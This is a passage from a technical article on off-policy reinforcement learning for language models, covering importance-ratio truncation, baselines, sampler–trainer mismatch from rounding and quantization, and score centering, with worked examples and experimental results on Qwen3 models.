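| Full ratio | 0.625 and 2.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Truncated at 2 | 0.625 and 2 | 0.25 − 0.05b | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| Truncated at 1 | 0.625 and 1 | 0.25 − 0.15b | 0.25 | 0.13 | −0.05 |
| Clipped to 0.8–1.2 | 0.8 and 1.2 | 0.32 − 0.2b | 0.32 | 0.16 | −0.08 |
| Masked outside 0.5–2 | 0.625 and 0 | 0.25 − 0.25b | 0.25 | 0.05 | −0.25 |
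| No weights | 1 and 1 | 0.4 − 0.3b | 0.4 | 0.16 | −0.2 |

Even with full ratios, the baseline affects the noise in the estimate. At b = 0.2, every sample yields an estimate of exactly 0.25. At b = 0.8, the mean reward of the data, right answers yield 0.0625 and wrong ones yield 1.

### Why long responses need limits

The importance ratio of a whole response is the product of its tokens' ratios, so small differences accumulate. Suppose that at every token the behaviour policy chooses between two options with equal probability, while the trained policy gives them 51% and 49%. Each token's ratio is then 1.02 or 0.98. The average ratio of the whole response is still 1, but its mean square is 1.0004 raised to the power of the number of tokens. One over the mean square is the effective sample size, expressed as the fraction of equally weighted responses that would be about as informative. It is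 67% for responses of 1,000 tokens but 1.8% for responses of 10,000 tokens, so a batch of 512 of the longer responses is about as informative as nine equally weighted ones.

Many programs instead weight each token by its own ratio, which stays much closer to 1. This ratio corrects only the choice of that token. The text before and after it still comes from the behaviour policy. Han and Hu explain that the update then follows the gradient of a substitute objective. A small enough step on this objective improves on the behaviour policy, but that policy may be worse than the current one, so the step can still make the current policy worse.

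Even a single token's ratio can be extreme. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, measured token ratios in a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many subnetworks. The generating and training programs gave a few tokens very different probabilities. With the exact ratios as weights, the upper bound on the gradient's mean squared error was more than twenty times the bound on its variance without weights. The actual error may be smaller, but a few tokens clearly dominate it.

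Yu and colleagues also found that a fixed cap mostly affects tokens to which the model gives a low probability, since a high probability leaves little room for the ratio to rise. They propose a cap of 1 + λ(1 − p) instead, where p is the trained policy's probability for the token and λ is a setting. In tests on three mixture-of-experts models, this cap gave the highest average accuracy over five mathematics benchmarks. Raising small ratios reduced accuracy, which makes sense because only large ratios cause extreme noise. The new cap spreads the truncation more evenly over tokens, but the mean weighted score is still generally not zero, so the baseline still affects the update.

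According to Liu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *ASymPO*, computing ratios also requires the training program to have every token's probability at the time of generation, matched to the exact token sequence and model version. They propose a method that doesn't use ratios. In their runs with stale data, responses with negative advantages sometimes became so improbable under the current policy that they dominated the loss, even though the advantages in each group summed to zero. Their method divides each response's loss by its current average negative log-probability per token, which makes the positive and negative parts of the loss equal in size. This does not make the two parts of the gradient equal, because the scores of different responses differ in length and direction.

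### The baseline term in TOPR

Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues (2025), in *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE*, derive the effect of the baseline for any truncation limit. Write ρ for the importance ratio of a response, L for the limit and g for the score. The truncated weight is the full ratio minus the excess over the limit. A baseline multiplied by the fully weighted score averages zero, so only the excess remains:

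update with baseline b = update without baseline + b · E[(ρ − min(ρ, L)) · g]

In the two-answer example with L = 1, only wrong answers have weights above the limit, and they exceed it by 1.5. Wrong answers have a score of −0.5 and make up 20% of the data, so the added term is b · 0.2 · 1.5 · (−0.5) = −0.15b, as calculated above.

The excess is positive only for responses that have become more than L times as probable as they were in the data. A positive baseline raises the probability of these responses further, and a negative one lowers it. Le Roux and colleagues describe a negative baseline as a softer KL penalty that acts only where the policy has moved far from the data. They also note that a positive baseline makes the policy more deterministic here, which is the opposite of what Chung and colleagues found with fresh data, where low baselines made policies commit too early. Truncation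 causes the effect here, while sampling noise caused the one that Chung and colleagues found.

The TOPR algorithm truncates the importance ratio at 1 for responses with negative rewards and gives responses with positive rewards a weight of 1. The fixed weight helps when a correct answer is improbable under the current policy, because the policy would hardly learn from that answer if it were weighted by its importance ratio, which would be close to zero.

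Le Roux and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B for one pass over responses the model had generated before training. Rewards were 1 for right answers and −1 for wrong ones, so a baseline b gave right answers a weight of 1 − b and wrong ones a weight of 1 + b. They treated this as changing the effective share of right answers in the data. On GSM8K, accuracy was highest when the effective share was about 10% to 20%, whether the actual share was 10% or 50%. For data with 50% right answers, that means a baseline between 0.6 and 0.8, well above the mean reward of 0.

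In the AsymRE experiments, baselines at or above the mean caused collapse. The difference from TOPR is probably due to the weights on wrong answers. AsymRE penalizes an old wrong answer at full strength no matter how improbable it has become. TOPR reduces the penalty as the answer's probability falls, so it can emphasize failures without pushing the policy away from them indefinitely.

Le Roux and colleagues also tested whether truncation is necessary. With their default settings, full importance ratios performed as well as TOPR, but the average gradient norm kept growing. Clipping the norm at 1 limited the harm from this growth. When they raised the limit to 100 and used data with 60% wrong answers, TOPR still improved the model, but with full ratios the share of responses with faulty reasoning rose from 12% before training to 31%.

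### How on-policy training becomes off-policy

A language model generates text one token at a time, but a training program can process all tokens of a finished response at once. Developers therefore sample responses with one program, an inference engine such as vLLM, and compute gradients with another, the training engine. In this setting, the inference engine's copy of the model is called the sampler, and the training engine's copy is called the trainer.

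The two engines can assign different probabilities to the same token even when they use the same weights. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of additions matters. *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (Marek and Ryabinin, 2026) gives an example in a 4-bit number format, where (0.5 + 0.5) + 2 is 3 but 0.5 + (0.5 + 2) is 2. Engines add numbers in different orders because they process text in blocks of different sizes. In a mixture-of-experts model, a tiny rounding difference can send a token through different subnetworks, which makes the disagreement much larger.

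Quantization adds to the difference. Many developers store the sampler's numbers with fewer bits than the trainer's to generate text faster. Stale weights, discussed in the previous section, also cause mismatch. If the sampler receives new weights partway through a response, different parts of it come from different policies. In tasks where a model uses a computer, some attempts take minutes and others take days, so the data can become very stale.

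*On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Zhou and Lan, 2026) lists several mismatches that come from errors or omissions in what the engines exchange. A sampler that excludes unlikely tokens has to report the probabilities after the exclusion, because those are the ones it used. If the system turns the response into text and then back into tokens, the trainer may receive different tokens from those the model chose. Developers can fix these problems completely by passing the right information.

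Rounding differences are harder to remove. Special software can make the order of additions independent of block size, but it takes considerable engineering work and uses the processors less efficiently. A 16-bit number format with finer rounding greatly reduces the mismatch but doesn't eliminate it. Marek and Ryabinin therefore look for an algorithm that tolerates the mismatch.

### Drift and signal

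Marek and Ryabinin apply the identity from the introduction separately at each token. Fix the prefix, meaning the prompt and the response so far. The sampler chooses the next token, and the trainer supplies the score. Without importance weights, the expected update from this token is

(expected advantage at the prefix) · (mean score) + (covariance of advantage and score)

They call the first term drift and the second term signal. The mean score is the average of the trainer's scores over tokens drawn from the sampler. It is zero if the two copies agree. Otherwise it points in the direction that makes the trainer's next-token probabilities more like the sampler's, as supervised training on the sampler's text would. A positive expected advantage therefore moves the trainer towards the sampler, and a negative one moves it away, whether or not the token affects the reward.

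Even a small mismatch can have a large effect, because the sampler is a copy of the trainer. Suppose a model can phrase a step in two ways that don't affect the answer, every response earns a reward of 1, and there is no baseline. The trainer gives each phrasing a probability of 50%, but rounding in the sampler raises the parameter θ by 0.1, so the sampler uses the first phrasing 52.5% of the time.

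If the sampler never changes, the trainer drifts to 52.5% and stops. But if the sampler receives the trainer's weights after every step, its θ stays 0.1 above the trainer's, so the trainer keeps drifting towards 100%, even though the rewards favour neither phrasing. In a language model, the same drift acts on thousands of choices that share parameters, and it can eventually damage the model's answers.

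A group-mean baseline reduces drift because it makes the average advantage for each prompt zero. But the expected advantage at a given prefix can be far from zero. Suppose half of the responses to a prompt begin well and are right 90% of the time, and the other half contain an early mistake and are right 10% of the time. The mean reward is 0.5, so the expected advantage is 0.4 after a good beginning and −0.4 after a mistake. At later tokens, the trainer moves towards the sampler in the responses that began well and away from it in those with an early mistake. Marek and Ryabinin point out that drift therefore remains at exactly the prefixes that contain information about success.

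### When a group mean is enough

Han and Hu determine when the remaining drift changes the total update. Their target is the covariance between the reward and the weighted score, which is the first term of the introduction's identity. This covariance equals the true policy gradient when the ratios are exact and computed for whole responses. With limited ratios, it generally differs from that gradient but still does not depend on the baseline.

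If the algorithm uses one weight for the whole response, a group mean is enough to estimate this target. For a given prompt, the average weighted score of a whole response is a single vector. Nobody could compute it, because it is a sum over all possible responses, but subtracting it from every weighted score in the group would not change the update. The change would be the vector times the sum of the advantages, which is zero. The group-mean estimate therefore equals the covariance on average, apart from the usual factor (G − 1)/G, however the program truncates, masks or clips the whole-response ratio.

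With a separate weight for each token, the average weighted score depends on the prefix, so it differs between responses to the same prompt. Han and Hu prove that a leave-one-out baseline, or a rescaled group mean, then produces their token-level target plus

Cov(reward, sum of the mean weighted scores at all prefixes of the response)

In the example with good and bad beginnings, suppose the mean weighted score at the next token is 0.1 after a good beginning and 0 after a mistake. The extra term from this token is 0.5 · 0.4 · 0.1 + 0.5 · (−0.4) · 0 = 0.02. If the mean weighted score were 0.1 in both cases, the two contributions would cancel. A group mean therefore removes only the part of the drift that does not vary with success. Response length can also contribute, since longer responses sum more of these mean scores. With exact token ratios, the mean weighted score is zero at every prefix,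 so the extra term disappears.

Shifting the group-mean baseline by a constant would not remove this term, because the correction has to differ between prefixes. A baseline equal to the expected reward at each prefix would remove it, but the algorithm would have to learn a value function to estimate that reward.

### Subtracting the expected score

Marek and Ryabinin correct the score instead of the reward. Their method, score centering, subtracts the mean score at each prefix from the score of the sampled token:

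centred score = score − Σ (sampler's probability of a token) · (trainer's score for that token)

This difference averages to zero under the sampler, so any baseline that does not depend on the token leaves the expected update unchanged. This requires no value function. Summing over all possible tokens is feasible, unlike summing over all possible responses.

In the two-answer example, the scores are 0.5 and −0.5, and their mean under the old data is 0.8 · 0.5 − 0.2 · 0.5 = 0.3. The centred scores are 0.2 and −0.8. The expected update is

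0.8 · (1 − b) · 0.2 + 0.2 · (−b) · (−0.8) = 0.16

for every b. The true gradient, however, is 0.25. Score centering removes drift but still measures the covariance over the sampler's choices instead of the trainer's.

Combining score centering with importance weights can reduce this error. The program first applies the truncated ratio and then subtracts the mean of the weighted score. For every baseline, the expected update in the example becomes 0.21 with truncation at 2 and 0.13 with truncation at 1. The value of 0.13 is further from the true gradient than the result of centering without weights. Both values match the column for b = 0.8 in the earlier table, because centering the score has the same expected effect as using the sampler's expected reward as the baseline.

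The sum over tokens requires the sampler's probability for every token in the vocabulary. For Qwen3 models, which have a vocabulary of about 152,000 tokens, storing these probabilities for 1,024 responses of 32,000 tokens would take about 20 terabytes. Marek and Ryabinin store only the probabilities of the 128 most probable tokens at each position and estimate the rest from the trainer's probabilities, rescaled so that the full distribution sums to 1. In all their tests, storing 128 or even 32 tokens worked as well as storing the full distribution. Run times with 128 tokens were within 1% of those without the correction.

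Han and Hu recommend score centering whenever a program limits token-level ratios. They recommend against it for whole-response ratios with a group mean, where it changes nothing. After centering, a program can use any constant baseline, even with one response per prompt. The resulting gradient estimate is less noisy than one with a group mean only if the constant is close to the variance-minimizing value, which differs between prompts. Han and Hu expect this value to lie above the mean reward.

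### Experiments on Qwen3 models

Marek and Ryabinin compared score centering with uncorrected policy gradient and with the importance-ratio rules of eight methods, including truncation, masking, PPO and DAPO. They applied each rule to the same plain policy gradient objective, with a group mean over eight responses, and took one gradient step per batch. The reward was 1 for right answers and −1 for wrong ones. They left each rule's limits at their defaults.

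The smaller experiments trained Qwen3-0.6B on Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target. In one test, Marek and Ryabinin added a random offset to the sampler's weights and kept it fixed throughout training. When they truncated importance weights at 2, training was stable with the smallest of three offsets but collapsed after about 180 and 40 steps with the larger two. With the largest offset, training remained stable only with score centering, either alone or combined with truncation or masking.

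They then tested more realistic mismatches. With an 8-bit sampler, score centering performed best, both alone and in combination. With a sampler that received new weights only every 64 steps, the combinations performed best and score centering alone fell behind. The example suggests that this happens because the covariance under the sampler can differ a lot from the true gradient when the two policies are far apart, even after the drift is gone.

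The largest experiment tested three levels of quantization while training Qwen3-30B-A3B, a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, on mathematics problems. The harsher levels also compressed the KV cache, which stores the model's intermediate results for earlier tokens.

| Sampler | Uncorrected | Truncation at 2 | Score centering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit floating point | stable, 58% | – | – |
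| 4-bit floating-point KV cache | collapse within 200 steps | 51% | 52% |
| 8-bit integers, 4-bit integer KV cache | below 5% | 12% | 30% |

The percentages are accuracies on the training problems. With mild quantization, the uncorrected method performed about as well as the corrected ones. With a 4-bit floating-point cache, score centering and truncation were practically equal. Score centering was clearly better only in the harshest setting, based on four runs with score centering and three with truncation.

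Marek and Ryabinin made these mismatches severe because milder ones did not separate the best methods in short runs. They expect mild drift to accumulate in the same way over longer training, but did not test this. Responses were also short, at most 512 tokens for Countdown and 1,024 for mathematics. The experiments therefore show that removing drift can prevent collapse under heavy quantization, but how much it helps in a typical long training run is still unknown.

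Li and colleagues repeated the comparison on Countdown with Qwen3-0.6B, running each method three times for 40 steps. Their quantized sampler used 8-bit floating-point numbers, and their stale sampler kept its initial weights throughout. The table shows test accuracy on 64 new problems. The untrained model solved 8.2%, and training with matching engines and fresh data raised this to 46.5%.

| Method | Quantized sampler | Stale sampler | Quantized and stale |
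|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 26.4% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Token ratios truncated at 2 | 43.2% | 20.9% | 27.1% |
| Score centering | 46.5% | 12.2% | 18.4% |
| Truncation and score centering | 46.0% | 32.0% | 30.5% |

These runs confirm that score centering alone is enough for a quantized sampler but not for a very stale one. Li and colleagues attribute this to how the mismatch develops. The log-probability gap from quantization stayed at about 0.02 per token, so centering removed the drift and left little bias. The gap from staleness started at zero and grew by two orders of magnitude as the trainer moved. Under score centering, the remaining bias made the trainer move further, which widened the gap and so increased the next step's bias.

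Importance ratios interrupt this loop only while most of them are close to 1. On Qwen3-1.7B with a stale sampler, the effective sample size of the token ratios fell below one half at step 11, and from then on the model trained with truncated ratios moved away from the models trained on fresh data. Li and colleagues therefore propose copying the trainer's weights to the sampler whenever the effective sample size falls below one half. They combine this with score centering to handle the rounding differences and PPO-style clipping to handle the stale weights. On Qwen3-1.7B, the extra copying prevented collapses that clipping alone did not prevent. On the smaller model, accuracy was about the same as with truncation and score centering.

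PPO kept working despite staleness in Marek and Ryabinin's runs but scored 0% in Li and colleagues'. Marek and Ryabinin computed the importance ratio between the trainer and the sampler, so the ratio included the effect of stale weights, and clipping could limit that effect. Li and colleagues computed it between the trainer and its own state just before each batch, and that ratio is close to 1 even if the sampler is dozens of steps behind.

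They also suggest that PPO failed under quantization in the earlier study because its ratio left out rounding differences. But that study computed every ratio from the probabilities logged by the sampler, so its ratios included those differences. PPO more likely failed because it drops samples according to the sign of their advantage, which brings back drift when rounding errors push ratios out of range.

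*Regularized Score Centering* (2026) instead handles stale data by adding a KL penalty at each token to keep the trainer close to the sampler. This limits how much the covariance under the sampler can differ from the true covariance.

### Fixed and refreshed samplers

The AsymRE experiments favoured a baseline below the mean reward, which increases the pull towards the behaviour policy. In Marek and Ryabinin's runs, this pull caused the instability. To examine the conflict, they trained Qwen3-1.7B on Countdown with a slightly altered sampler, running each of several reward schemes three times. When the sampler stayed fixed, training was stable only with nonnegative rewards of 1 and 0. When the sampler received the trainer's weights after every step, those rewards were the least stable and group-centred rewards the most stable.

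With a fixed sampler and nonnegative rewards, the trainer approaches a fixed target, so the expected update shrinks as it gets closer. Negative rewards lower the log-probabilities of old responses, and this can continue indefinitely because log-probabilities have no lower limit. Fresh data largely removes this problem, since a policy rarely generates responses it has made very improbable.

When the sampler is refreshed, the target moves. In the example with two phrasings, a reward of 1 and a baseline of b produce a drift proportional to 1 − b. The trainer keeps moving indefinitely, following its sampler if b is below 1 and going in the opposite direction if b is above 1. Only a baseline equal to the mean reward stops the drift. Group-centred rewards come closest to this, but they leave some drift at individual prefixes.

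The effect of lowering the baseline depends on what causes the mismatch, as well as on how often the sampler receives new weights. Arnal and colleagues also refreshed their sampler, every 250 steps, and a lowered baseline still helped. If rounding differences are negligible, each refresh closes the gap between sampler and trainer, and the gap reopens only because the trainer moves. The lowered baseline pulls the trainer back towards the sampler, which works against that movement. A constant rounding offset remains after every refresh, so the same pull keeps moving the trainer in the direction of the offset. Lowering the baseline can therefore stabilize training when the mismatch comes mainly from old weights and destabilize it when the mismatch comes mainly from quantization.
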